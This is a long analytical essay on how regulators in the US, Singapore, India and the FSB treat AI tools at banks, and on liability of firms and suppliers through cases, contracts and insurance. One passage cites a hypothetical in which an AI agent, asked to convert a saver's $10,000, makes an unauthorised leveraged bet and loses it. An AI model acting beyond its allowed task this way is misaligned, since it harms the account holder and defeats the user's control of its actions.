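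The exclusion also goes further than the definition requires. If a bank asks a language model for a borrower's probability of default and gets "4%", the output is a quantitative estimate, but the bank could treat the tool as outside the guidance because it is generative AI. A simple regression that produces the same 4% would probably be covered.

Many tools combine both kinds of technology, as when a language model supplies one input to a conventional credit model. The guidance covers the conventional model, and its validators are supposed to examine the quality of the model's inputs. They can hardly do that without testing the language model.

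It is also unclear whether the agencies' principles cover retrieval tools. The agencies apply them to non-generative AI, and the smaller model that turns passages into lists of numbers doesn't generate anything. But whether the closeness scores computed from those numbers are "quantitative estimates" is debatable, and the agencies probably weren't thinking of them. A bank could still reasonably validate this part by asking 200 questions about recent accounts and counting how often the search finds the latest filing. In case A, this would have tested the part that failed.

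### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC announced its framework in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence*, on November 4, 2026. The term comes from an executive order and covers the same technologies as "artificial intelligence", so it doesn't mean that banks are using machines smarter than people. The OCC wrote the framework with the help of an AI tool and says that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

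It has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars. The middle column below summarises the OCC's pillars, and the last column applies them to case A, where the tool took an interest expense from an old filing.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | In case A |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool may do | Whether the bank approved it to supply figures for loan decisions |
| Risk | What happens if an answer is unfit for use | A company that fails the bank's lending rule appears to pass |
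| Control | What prevents harmful output or actions | A date filter, and removal of filings once newer ones arrive |
| Oversight | Who monitors the tool and who is accountable | A named owner for the document store |
| Resilience | How the bank contains and repairs a failure | A way to find every other memo that used the old filing |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls work | Test results, and records of the source of each figure |

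According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC says that a bank's board and senior management may name accountable executives, assign an owner to each use and receive reports on the important ones. The bank may also keep a complete inventory and require approval at each main stage of a tool's life. This is the closest that federal bank supervisors have come to the British approach, but these steps are optional, so an American bank can choose not to name anyone.

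The framework also refers examiners to the April guidance, even though that guidance excludes generative AI. It describes some model risk principles as instructive for these tools, as long as the bank adapts them to the tools' fast changes, variable answers and dependence on suppliers. The exclusion may therefore matter less at national banks than it first seemed.

### How the OCC ranks risk

The OCC offers an illustrative method for sorting tools into risk tiers. A tool's tier depends less on its technical sophistication than on the consequences of a failure, how much agency the bank has given the tool and how closely people oversee it. Relevant details include whether a mistake can be reversed, how sensitive the data are and which other systems the tool can reach. A higher-risk use may call for tighter limits on autonomy, closer human oversight and more independent validation.

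This is a sensible way to rank tools, because a bank that looked only at sophistication might spend months on a sophisticated research assistant that nobody relies on and ignore a simple program that moves money. In a similar example, the OCC says a simple agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

However, the example would mislead the bank in case A. Its tool also helps with internal drafting, but the tool's real influence comes from one figure in the memo. A hurried risk manager might put the tool in a low tier because it has no access to payments and an employee signs every memo. It would be better to classify the tool by what the bank would do differently if that figure were wrong, which is refuse the loan.

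US bank supervisors intend to pay less attention to uses of generative AI that are labelled low-risk. Campbell (2026, *Bowman*) reported in July that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter regulation of these uses.

The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A bad loan is a credit risk whether an analyst or a language model misread the accounts. This keeps the head of lending from handing the problem to an AI department, but a fault shared by several departments may look minor in each. If lending, investment research and customer service use the same document store, one missing filing can cause three small problems, and someone has to add them up to see the full effect. The OCC says examiners can use the framework to find such links, but banks don't have to combine their AI risks into one total.

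### The state examiners' guide

State regulators published their own guide to examining AI seven weeks before the OCC did. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, their umbrella group, released it on September 16, 2026, for examiners of state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to a press release on Targeted News Service. The guide contains questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). Unlike SR 26-2, it covers generative AI (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026).

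Pape notes that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks by number, but several of the largest, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, have national charters and answer to the OCC. State-chartered banks also have a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. A state examiner may therefore ask such a bank for records on its language model that the joint federal guidance doesn't mention.

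The guide could matter more at nonbank lenders, which include many mortgage and online lenders. Most of them have no federal supervisor checking their general soundness, so the state examiner may be the only official who asks how the tool works. By November the states were making AI part of routine supervision and setting more concrete expectations for what firms document, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

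The list of documents for examiners to request may be the most useful part for accountability. A bank that knows an examiner will ask for its test results has a reason to run the tests, and it also has to find out who keeps the results.

### Does unenforceable guidance leave nobody answerable?

Critics argue that the federal agencies have given up too much. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasted the agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, with state attorneys general, who wanted Congress to do the opposite. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks who is accountable if an AI agent's decisions have a disparate impact.

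The OCC's November framework addresses only part of this criticism. It sets no expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks aren't expected to use it to assess themselves.

The agencies' defenders reply that the law behind the guidance hasn't changed. Federal agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe or unsound practice, fine the bank and remove the people responsible, whatever technology the bank used. The OCC repeated in November that it expects banks to operate safely, soundly and lawfully with both new and old technology. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

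Banks also typically comply closely with guidance that doesn't bind them, as Schroeder (2026) wrote in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*. This is plausible, because a bank meets the same examiners every year and has little to gain from antagonizing them.

The bank is still accountable, but its duty to answer for a model before anything goes wrong has weakened. When an examiner could cite the 2011 guidance as the normal standard, a missing validation report reflected badly on the bank even if the model had never made a mistake. With a language model, the examiner now has to explain why the lack of a test is unsafe, and the bank can reply that the agencies left the choice of controls to it.

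That argument became harder for examiners to make in August 2026, when the OCC and the FDIC adopted final rules that direct them to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). An untested tool may not count as a material risk if it hasn't yet lost much money. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, citing risks from AI, has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

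A fair argument for the narrower focus is that examiners have limited time, and a bank can pass every paperwork check and still fail because it made bad loans. But this focus works better for risks already visible in the accounts than for faults that build up unnoticed in a document store.

### Case A before an American examiner

Suppose the bank in case A is a national bank with $40 billion in assets and $4 billion in equity. An OCC examiner picks the defaulted loan from a sample and sees that the memo gives an interest expense of 20m, while the latest accounts show 40m.

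SR 26-2 would hardly help the examiner, because it covers neither the language model nor simple arithmetic such as dividing 60 by 20. The 2011 guidance might not have helped much more, because the bank could have argued that a tool for reading filings doesn't produce estimates.

The examiner could at least draw on the November framework to ask who owns the document store, whether anyone tested the search with figures that change from year to year, and how many other memos used the same filing. Even if the bank had no answers, the examiner couldn't criticise it just for departing from the framework.

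The most promising route for examiners is to apply the agencies' long-standing safety and soundness standards, which call on banks to consider a borrower's financial condition before committing to a loan. A lender that relies on old financial statements when newer ones are available does this badly, whether a person or an AI tool found the figures. The examiner can describe the problem as poor underwriting, and the bank can't answer that generative AI is exempt.

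Whether the examiner pursues it probably depends on the amount at stake. Assume that the bank makes 600 business loans a year, averaging $10 million, and that the tool uses an outdated filing for 4% of them, or 24 loans. In a quarter of those, the old figure lifts a company over the bank's limit. That makes six loans, or $60 million. If 10% of them default and the bank loses 40% of each defaulted loan, the expected loss is

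$60m × 0.10 × 0.40 = $2.4m a year.

This loss is 0.06% of the bank's equity, and an examiner looking for material financial risks could easily decide not to pursue it. Now suppose the document store stops taking new filings and every memo uses old figures. On the same assumptions, 150 loans worth $1.5 billion would wrongly pass, with an expected loss of $60 million, or 1.5% of equity. The expected loss from the same missing control would be 25 times as large, and the examiner would have a much better case for pursuing it.

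Supervisors would therefore do the most good by asking about the store while the loss is still $2.4 million. In case B, the bank loses so little that the error may never count as a material financial risk, no matter how often it happens. The applicant has to rely on consumer and fair-lending law instead.

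## Singapore, India and the Financial Stability Board on the responsibility of the firm

In April 2026 the American banking agencies left generative AI out of their joint guidance. Six months later Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. India's securities regulator had gone further in 2025, with a binding rule that makes a firm solely responsible for what its AI tools produce. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, has published recommended practices.

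Singapore, India and the Financial Stability Board all expect the firm that uses a model to take responsibility for it, even when another company built it. Whether this is fair, and whether it makes the tools safer, depends on what the firm can find out about the model and whom it can press to fix faults.

### Singapore's guidelines

MAS issued its guidelines on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026), in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*, reports that under these guidelines the board and senior management should oversee AI risks "with clear accountabilities", which includes deciding how much risk the firm will accept and setting its policies. In guidelines from 2020, MAS already asks firms to identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions.

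CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that a firm is accountable for the AI in the services it delivers, including AI that third parties developed, operate or provide. The word "operate" covers language models that a bank rents over the internet and does not run itself.

The guidelines have four parts: oversight, risk management systems, controls over each tool's life cycle, and the firm's capability. The November 2025 draft had the same four, and Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes how they were meant to work:

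1. List. The firm finds out where it uses AI and keeps an inventory of those uses.
2. Rate. It assesses each use by its impact (what happens to the firm, its customers and others if the tool fails), its complexity, and the firm's reliance on it, which depends on the tool's autonomy and how closely people oversee it.
3. Control. It chooses controls to match the rating, covering matters such as data, testing, human oversight and third-party AI.
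4. Staff. It makes sure that its people and computer systems are up to the job.

The inventory lists uses, so a chatbot that both summarises leases and assesses borrowers should have two entries with different ratings. The hard part is finding unapproved uses, such as a loan officer pasting files into a public chatbot.

The impact rating also helps the applicant in case B, whom the bank refused because of someone else's default. The Singapore draft counts harm to customers as well as harm to the bank, while the American approach focuses on material financial risks. Under the Singapore draft, a tool that can wrongly refuse people should therefore get a high rating even if its mistakes cost the bank nothing.

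For third-party AI, the draft expected firms to consider how open the provider is about how it handles key risks. If the provider discloses little, the bank is still responsible and has to make up for the missing information with its own tests, limit what the tool may do, or choose another tool.

### What changed from the draft, and what force the guidelines have

The clearest change from the draft is the timetable. Linklaters notes that the draft proposed a single 12-month transition period. The final version has two deadlines, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Oversight and risk management systems are due on 7 October 2027, and life cycle controls and capability are due a year later.

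The sequence makes sense, since a bank can't choose controls for tools it hasn't found. But the draft put testing, human oversight and checks on third-party AI among the life cycle controls. If the final text does the same, MAS will give banks until October 2028 to adopt the measures most likely to catch the error in case B. By then a bank could have known for a year that a tool was high-risk without having tested it properly.

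Third-party AI also became more prominent, though perhaps only in presentation. The draft treated it as one of several life cycle controls, while Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that MAS's announcement made it one of four key expectations. MAS has put off the question of extra guidance on AI agents and plans to consult on it in 2027.

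The guidelines aren't legally binding, unlike the notices and directions that MAS can also issue. Departing from a guideline is not an offence and doesn't attract a civil penalty, but it can affect MAS's overall assessment of how risky the firm is. Hogan Lovells expect AI governance to become part of routine inspections. The American guidance is also non-binding, but the agencies there promised that non-compliance would not lead to supervisory criticism, and MAS has made no such promise to banks in Singapore.

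None of this gives the applicant in case B a new claim against the bank. She benefits only if MAS's attention makes the bank more careful.

Firms in Singapore also have more detailed guidance than British managers do. In March 2026 MAS published a handbook with case studies, developed with a consortium of banks, insurers and other firms. It covers generative and agentic AI and contains 17 recommendations, each with suggested actions. British critics of the FCA have asked for something similar. Because the industry helped to write the handbook, it may leave out practices that most firms find inconvenient.

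### India's rule for securities firms

In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the country's securities markets, added a provision on AI to its regulations on intermediaries, such as brokers and portfolio managers. A regulated person that uses AI tools, at any scale, is "solely responsible" for the privacy, security and integrity of investors' data, for the output of the tools it relies on, and for compliance with the law. The tools covered include software that a firm uses only internally.

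The rule doesn't cover bank lending, which the Reserve Bank of India regulates, so neither case A nor case B would fall under it. It would cover an Indian broker whose tool recommended too many shares to a client close to retirement.

The main effect of the "solely responsible" provision is to stop a firm from blaming the model's developer or the tool's supplier. It is probably less harsh than it sounds, because a bad output isn't automatically a violation. SEBI or the client would still have to point to a duty that the firm breached in giving the advice, such as the duty to recommend suitable investments. The provision also doesn't set the amount a firm owes a client.

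It is also addressed to the firms that SEBI regulates, so it seems to make only the firm answerable to SEBI. It doesn't obviously stop a broker from recovering its loss from the supplier under their contract.

SEBI's provision has no exception for firms that took reasonable steps, whereas a manager under the British Senior Managers Regime can avoid a penalty by showing that they took such steps. A broker that tested its tool thoroughly is therefore as responsible for the output as one that never tested it, although SEBI could take the testing into account when deciding on a penalty.

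### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The FSB published a draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), on 10 June 2026 and a final version in mid-October. Both versions have twelve practices. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) and Lai's *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (2026) reported the final version's release, and the Bank of Japan calls it the final report in its notice, *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について* (2026).

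In the draft, the first four concern governance of the whole firm. The board and senior management set the approach to AI, and the firm defines responsibilities throughout the organisation. Six more deal with individual uses, including how to assess their risk, test them and oversee them. Under one of these, firms should consider a more explainable type of AI where appropriate and feasible, or compensate with other controls.

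The last two practices cover cyber risks and third parties. Under the draft, firms that use third parties should look at performance, transparency, data quality, the supply chain, business continuity and concentration (the dependence of many firms on a few suppliers).

Concentration is the hardest of these risks for a single firm to manage. If an update made a widely used model misread a common type of accounts, hundreds of banks could make the same mistake in the same week, and each would see only its own few bad loans. A bank can reduce its own exposure by keeping a second model ready, but it can't see how many other banks depend on the first.

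The FSB calls the practices a "menu", from which smaller firms may adopt only the relevant ones. The FSB (2026) said in June that it did not intend them as an international standard. Following them does not excuse a firm from local law. They may still matter in practice because national supervisors wrote them together. According to Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), they are likely to influence supervision.

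A deputy managing director of MAS led the work on the draft, so its resemblance to Singapore's guidelines is unsurprising. Its position in the United States is rather odd, because the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman chaired the committee and presented the report, saying it "establishes clear safeguards". The report gives American banks an international list that covers generative AI, which the Federal Reserve's own guidance on models excludes.

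### Should the firm carry all the responsibility?

The simplest argument for making the firm solely responsible is that the customer then knows whom to approach. In case B, the fault might lie with the bank, the tool supplier, the model developer or a credit bureau, and the applicant can't tell which. If the bank has to answer regardless, it can't send her to the others. Sole responsibility is also practical because MAS and SEBI supervise financial firms and generally have little power over a model developer in California.

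Sole responsibility can also give the firm a stronger reason to test. Let L be the yearly loss to customers that a test would prevent, c the cost of the test, and s the share of the loss that the firm has to pay. A firm that cares only about money runs the test if

s × L > c.

Suppose the test costs $30,000 and prevents $50,000 of losses. A bank that pays for all the losses (s = 1) saves $20,000 by testing. If the supplier owes half, the test saves the bank only $25,000 in compensation, less than the test costs. The bank skips the test and hopes the supplier will run one, while the supplier may be hoping the bank will.

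Sole responsibility leads a bank to test only if enough customers claim. If one wronged customer in five claims, the bank expects to pay $10,000 instead of $50,000, and it won't test even if it is solely responsible. In case B the share who claim may be much lower, so a duty to give accurate reasons for refusals could encourage testing more than making the bank solely responsible. A supervisor can also insist on the test directly, as Singapore's does in its guidelines.

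A bank that can't inspect a model can still test its answers for racial bias or reliance on outdated filings. If it finds a fault, it can add a filter, change the prompt or stop using the tool for that purpose. The bank, unlike its customers, also chose to use the tool. These facts weaken critics' objection that it is unfair to make a firm answer for a model it can't inspect.

The objection is stronger when the model changes, because only the developer or supplier can notify the bank of an update. A bank that carries all the responsibility has to require that notice in its contract.

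Small firms have trouble getting anything by contract. Suppose 40 small lenders use the same tool, and a fault in it costs each of them $3,000 a year in compensation. The supplier could fix the fault for $10,000, far less than the lenders' combined loss of $120,000 a year. But no lender will spend $10,000 to save $3,000, and one that did would be helping 39 competitors for free. The supplier loses nothing unless its customers leave, and switching tools probably costs a lender more than $3,000. A single large bank losing $120,000 a year would pay for the repair or insist that the supplier make it.

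If the supplier had to bear just a tenth of the losses, it would owe $12,000 a year and would fix the fault. The lenders' incentive would barely weaken. In the earlier example, a bank with 90% of the responsibility would still save $45,000 by spending $30,000 on the test. So a small share for the supplier could remove much of the bargaining problem without giving firms a reason to stop testing. (The numbers are invented, and a supplier with a fault that is expensive to fix would need a larger share.)

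Lighter rules for small firms don't solve this problem. The FSB's practices and Singapore's guidelines let a small firm do less paperwork, but they don't reduce its responsibility to customers. That is fair to customers, who lose just as much when the adviser is small. It is less useful to them if the adviser goes bankrupt, because a firm can be solely responsible and still lack the money to pay.

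The best arrangement is probably to hold the firm fully accountable to the customer and the regulator, while giving the supplier duties that a contract can't remove. Requiring suppliers to give notice of updates and disclose test results would be a sensible start. The EU's AI Act comes closer to this than Singapore's or India's approach does, because it will impose duties directly on the providers of credit tools.

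### Leniency for a first error

A committee appointed by the Reserve Bank of India, which supervises the country's banks, proposed a softer approach in August 2025. It reasoned that AI systems are probabilistic, so even a careful firm will sometimes get a wrong result. It recommended that supervisors be lenient about a first or one-off error if the firm had safeguards in place, such as audits, incident reporting and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail). Firms would lose this leniency for repeated breaches, gross negligence or failure to fix a known problem, and they would remain liable for customers' losses. The committee also wanted a system for reporting AI incidents in which supervisors are tolerant of firms that report in good faith.

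The proposal has no force unless the Reserve Bank adopts it. Both it and SEBI's rule keep the firm responsible to its customers, so they conflict less than they seem to. The committee would relax only how the supervisor treats the firm. It had reason to worry about discouraging firms from using AI, since only about a fifth of the 612 institutions it surveyed were using or developing it.

The argument for leniency is that it encourages banks to report errors that supervisors would otherwise never hear about. Suppose the penalty for an error is 10m rupees, and a supervisor has a 20% chance of discovering one that the bank hides. Reporting the error costs 10m, while hiding it costs 0.2 × 10m = 2m on average, so a bank acting in its financial interest hides it. If supervisors waive the penalty for a reported first error, reporting becomes cheaper than hiding it. Raising the penalty for hidden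 errors above 50m rupees would also make reporting cheaper, but it wouldn't reassure an employee who is already afraid of being blamed.

Whether leniency makes banks careless depends on the condition about safeguards. Suppose that testing lowers the yearly chance of a serious error from 10% to 2%, and that the bank hides its errors when reporting them isn't in its interest.

| | Expected penalty without testing | Expected penalty with testing | Saved by testing |
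|---|---|---|---|
| No leniency | 200,000 rupees | 40,000 rupees | 160,000 rupees |
| Leniency only for banks that test | 200,000 rupees | 0 | 200,000 rupees |

Leniency gives the bank more reason to test, because testing now qualifies it for a waiver, but it removes a reason to do better than the minimum. A further test that cut the chance of error from 2% to 1% would have saved 20,000 rupees in expected penalties before, and now it saves nothing. How well leniency works therefore depends on how good the required safeguards are, since banks will settle for an annual audit that nobody reads if that is enough to qualify.

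Leniency would also sometimes leave in place the largest cost of admitting an error, which is compensation. In the AXA Rosenberg case, which involved a conventional model, the compensation was nearly nine times the penalty, and the firm would still have owed all the compensation under the Indian proposal. A waiver is more likely to persuade firms to disclose errors when the fine is large compared with the compensation.

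"First error" is difficult to define for software. One outdated filing can spoil 24 loan memos, which could count as one error or 24. Counting by firm would also treat large banks harshly. With one tool and a 5% yearly chance of a serious error, a small lender has a 95% chance of getting through a year without any. A bank with 50 such tools, failing independently, has a 72% chance of at least two:

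1 − 0.95⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 0.72.

If each wrong answer counted as a separate error, even a careful bank would quickly use up its leniency. Counting errors by cause works better. All the wrong answers that come from the same outdated filing count as one error, and a second outdated filing counts as a repeat if the bank had said it had fixed the process.

In aviation, by comparison, the US regulator waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to a programme run by NASA within ten days. The waiver excludes crimes and accidents, and pilots who have broken the rules in the previous five years don't qualify. The programme has received more than a million reports, so people seem willing to report mistakes on these terms.

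But pilots have a strong reason to stay careful, because their own lives are at risk. A bank in case A is also exposed to its own mistakes, so leniency there carries little risk. In case B, the penalty may be the bank's main reason for care. Supervisors could still waive it, but only if the bank also finds the people it wrongly refused, tells them what happened and reconsiders their applications.

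## Claims against suppliers, contracts and insurance

Regulators mostly hold the firm responsible for its tools, whoever built them. That leaves open whether the firm can recover its loss from the supplier, and whether an injured customer can sue the supplier directly. No court appears to have decided either question for a language model in lending or investment advice. The closest rulings concern an airline's website and software for screening job applicants.

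### An airline answers for its chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still claim the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a refund within a week, but the airline refused.

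In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer won a negligent misrepresentation claim at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Such a claim requires that the airline owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers had no reason to trust one part of the site over another.

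Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (Two slips of C$10 in the tribunal's arithmetic left the damages C$20 below what its own figures imply.)

The reasoning fits a bank whose chatbot misstates a fee or promises a refund. It doesn't help the applicant in case B, whom the bank refused because of someone else's default, because she never relied on anything the bank told her. Business Law Today notes that the decision didn't come from a court, so it has limited weight even in Canada. Air Canada gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked, and ChatGPT had not yet come out, so the chatbot may have been repeating text that an employee wrote.

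The tribunal also didn't decide whether a contract term could have protected the airline, because Air Canada relied on its terms but never produced them. A bank defending a similar claim would probably produce its terms.

AI agents raise the same issue with larger sums. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) imagines an agent that is supposed to convert a saver's $10,000 into Canadian dollars but makes an unauthorised leveraged bet and loses it all. Lichtenberg writes that nobody currently has to repay the money. That is probably close to the truth if the saver connected a general-purpose agent to her own account, but it is too strong if a bank provided the agent, because the bank would have as much trouble denying responsibility for it as Air Canada had with its chatbot.

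### A supplier of hiring software in court

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes the case of Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability. He applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and the companies rejected him every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

The main federal laws against job discrimination cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally. She also rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, according to the law firm Seyfarth, but let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that it was the employers' agent. On the facts Mobley alleged, employers had handed part of their hiring to software that was "participating in the decisionmaking process".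 She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, where the supplier contributes nothing to the choice.

In May 2025 the judge allowed people with the same age-discrimination claim to join the case against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. A ruling in June 2026 also let claims under California law proceed. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that Workday argued it couldn't be liable where the employer wasn't. The court replied that under California law an agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination.

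No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company asked the judge on 10 November 2026 to break up the group bringing age claims and prevent further group claims. Workday said it was a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, and that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of the people who had joined the group. It also said that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not.

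That comparison proves less than it seems to, because people join such a lawsuit after employers have rejected or ignored them. Their outcomes would look alike even if the software were badly biased. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared with the features on and off. But Workday's point shows how hard it is for any one person to prove that they were denied a job because of the software. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

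Workday also argues that federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have agreed, HR Dive reports, but the California court has not.

### Could a lender's supplier be an agent?

An agent normally acts under the control of the person it works for, but a bank can't inspect or direct a supplier's model. Chang argues that the right to control is enough, even if nobody exercises it. An employer can switch off Workday's features, overrule a recommendation or end the contract, and a lender can do the same with a credit tool.

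Chang would decide whether a supplier is an agent by how much its tool influences the customer's decision. Software that rejects people on its own makes its supplier an agent, and so do recommendations that the customer's staff nearly always follow. The Court of Justice used a similar test when it held SCHUFA responsible for scores that lenders draw on strongly. A database that neither scores nor filters people is only a tool, and a developer that only publishes a model for others to download is not an agent.

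This line works badly for case B. The tool retrieved the wrong person's record and an employee refused the loan, so the supplier looks more like the seller of a database. It could escape liability even though the retrieval caused the harm.

A case like Mobley's against a supplier of credit tools would also face legal obstacles. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act's definition of a creditor doesn't include "any agent". Regulation B does cover anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions, and an applicant could argue that this includes a company whose tool recommends refusals. But the claims that survived in Mobley concern disparate impact, which the CFPB's 2026 rule removed from Regulation B. An applicant would therefore have better prospects with a claim about a mortgage, where the Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact, or under a favourable state law.

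Suppliers object that this kind of liability could paralyse the software industry. Chang replies that staffing agencies have operated under it for decades. The comparison is imperfect, because one flaw in Workday's software could affect applicants at many of its 11,500 customers at once, a scale no staffing agency's mistake could reach. But a supplier with thousands of customers is also well placed to pay for proper testing.

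The opposite result is easier to predict when a user asks a general-purpose chatbot a question and judges the answer. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a man sued for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about him. The journalist had recognised the error within about an hour and a half, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. Chang treats the journalist as the person who made the decision. On that view, an analyst who asks a chatbot about a filing would also remain responsible for using the answer, as would most savers who do the same.

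### How contracts divide the loss

Many banks buy a tool from a supplier that rents the underlying model from a developer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of the OpenAI services agreement are a good guide to developers' default terms. Large banks can negotiate better terms but rarely publish them.

A warranty is a promise about a product that entitles the customer to compensation if the promise is false. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, but it doesn't guarantee accurate content. Anthropic also disclaims accuracy, and it requires its customers to decide where human review is appropriate and to warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them.

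Both developers cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI's cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

An indemnity is a promise to cover what someone else has to pay a third party. OpenAI and Anthropic will indemnify customers against claims that the companies' services infringe intellectual property, but not against claims about wrong or biased answers. Under OpenAI's terms, the customer must indemnify OpenAI against claims related to any application the customer builds. If the applicant in case B sued OpenAI over the bank's loan tool, the bank might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages. Anthropic's terms could have a similar effect, because the customer's indemnity covers claims about data the customer provided, such as the stray credit record.

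A supplier that loses a claim might therefore bear none of the cost. Chang sees no problem with this, since the law determines who is liable to the victim and the companies can divide the cost between themselves. The applicant gets paid either way, but if the bank always ends up paying, the supplier has little reason to fix its tool.

An audit right lets the customer check the supplier's work. OpenAI gives customers a copy of an independent audit report once a year on request, but the report covers security, so a bank couldn't use it to check whether the model recommends higher rates for Black applicants. OpenAI also agrees to notify customers if an update materially reduces the service's functionality, but whether a widening racial gap in recommended rates would count is debatable.

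### Who bears a loss of 30m?

Suppose the bank in case A loses 30m on the loan it made because of an old filing. It paid the tool supplier 1m over the previous twelve months, and the contract caps liability at that amount.

| Outcome of the dispute | Supplier pays | Bank bears |
|---|---|---|
| The disclaimer holds and the supplier broke no other promise | 0 | 30m |
| The supplier broke a promise, and the cap applies | 1m | 29m |
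| The same, with a negotiated cap of five years' fees | 5m | 25m |
| Gross negligence, with an exception to the cap | Up to 30m | The rest |

Under the standard cap, the bank bears almost 97% of the loss even if it wins its claim. The supplier would also argue that a bad loan is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes altogether, and that the bank's analyst should have noticed the filing's date. The model developer would probably pay nothing in any of these cases, because its model read the old filing correctly.

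The cap is easier to defend than it looks. Assume the supplier has 50 such customers, and that each has a 2% chance per year of losing 30m through the supplier's fault. Covering those losses in full would cost

0.02 × 30m = 0.6m per customer a year,

so the fee would have to rise from 1m to at least 1.6m. A missing date filter would probably be missing for all 50 banks, and two large losses in one year would exceed the supplier's entire revenue. The bank can reduce the risk much more cheaply by comparing a few memos a month with the latest accounts.

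The disclaimer is harder to defend than the cap. With only the cap, the supplier would still expect to pay 50 × 0.02 × 1m = 1m a year, which is more than enough reason to build a date filter. If the contract also disclaims accuracy, the supplier may expect to pay nothing. A bank with limited bargaining power would therefore do better to ask for a narrow promise than for a higher cap. A supplier can promise that the search will return the latest filing in the store, and the bank can test that, but no supplier can honestly promise that every answer will be right.

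The contract doesn't bind the applicant in case B, so the cap doesn't limit what she can claim. But she would have difficulty finding a legal basis for a claim against a company she has never dealt with.

### Glia's guarantee

In March 2026 Glia (2026), which provides customer-service AI to more than 700 banks and credit unions, announced a much bolder promise, a contractual guarantee that its system would not present hallucinations to their customers. The language model works out what the customer wants, and the system then replies with information the bank has approved. Glia claimed in its own press release that this design makes harm from hallucinations "actually impossible".

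In July Glia (2026) introduced two more flexible modes, one that rephrases approved answers and another that composes new ones from approved documents. It described only the strict mode, which gives answers exactly as approved, as protected by the guarantee. A bank that switches modes to make its chatbot sound more natural may lose the protection when it needs it more, because the answers are no longer approved word for word.

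An approved answer can also be wrong. If the bank forgets to update an interest rate, the chatbot will repeat the old rate to every customer who asks, and this may not count as a hallucination. A correct answer to a question the customer didn't ask may not count either. Glia gives its system's understanding rate as "92%+", so the contract's definition of a hallucination matters a good deal.

In *Three AI Safety Questions* (2026), Glia says its guarantee is in section 2.5 of its services agreement and promises that "Glia is on the hook, not your institution". But Glia doesn't say there, or in either press release, how much it would pay if the guarantee failed, or whether the bank would receive compensation, a refund or only a repair.

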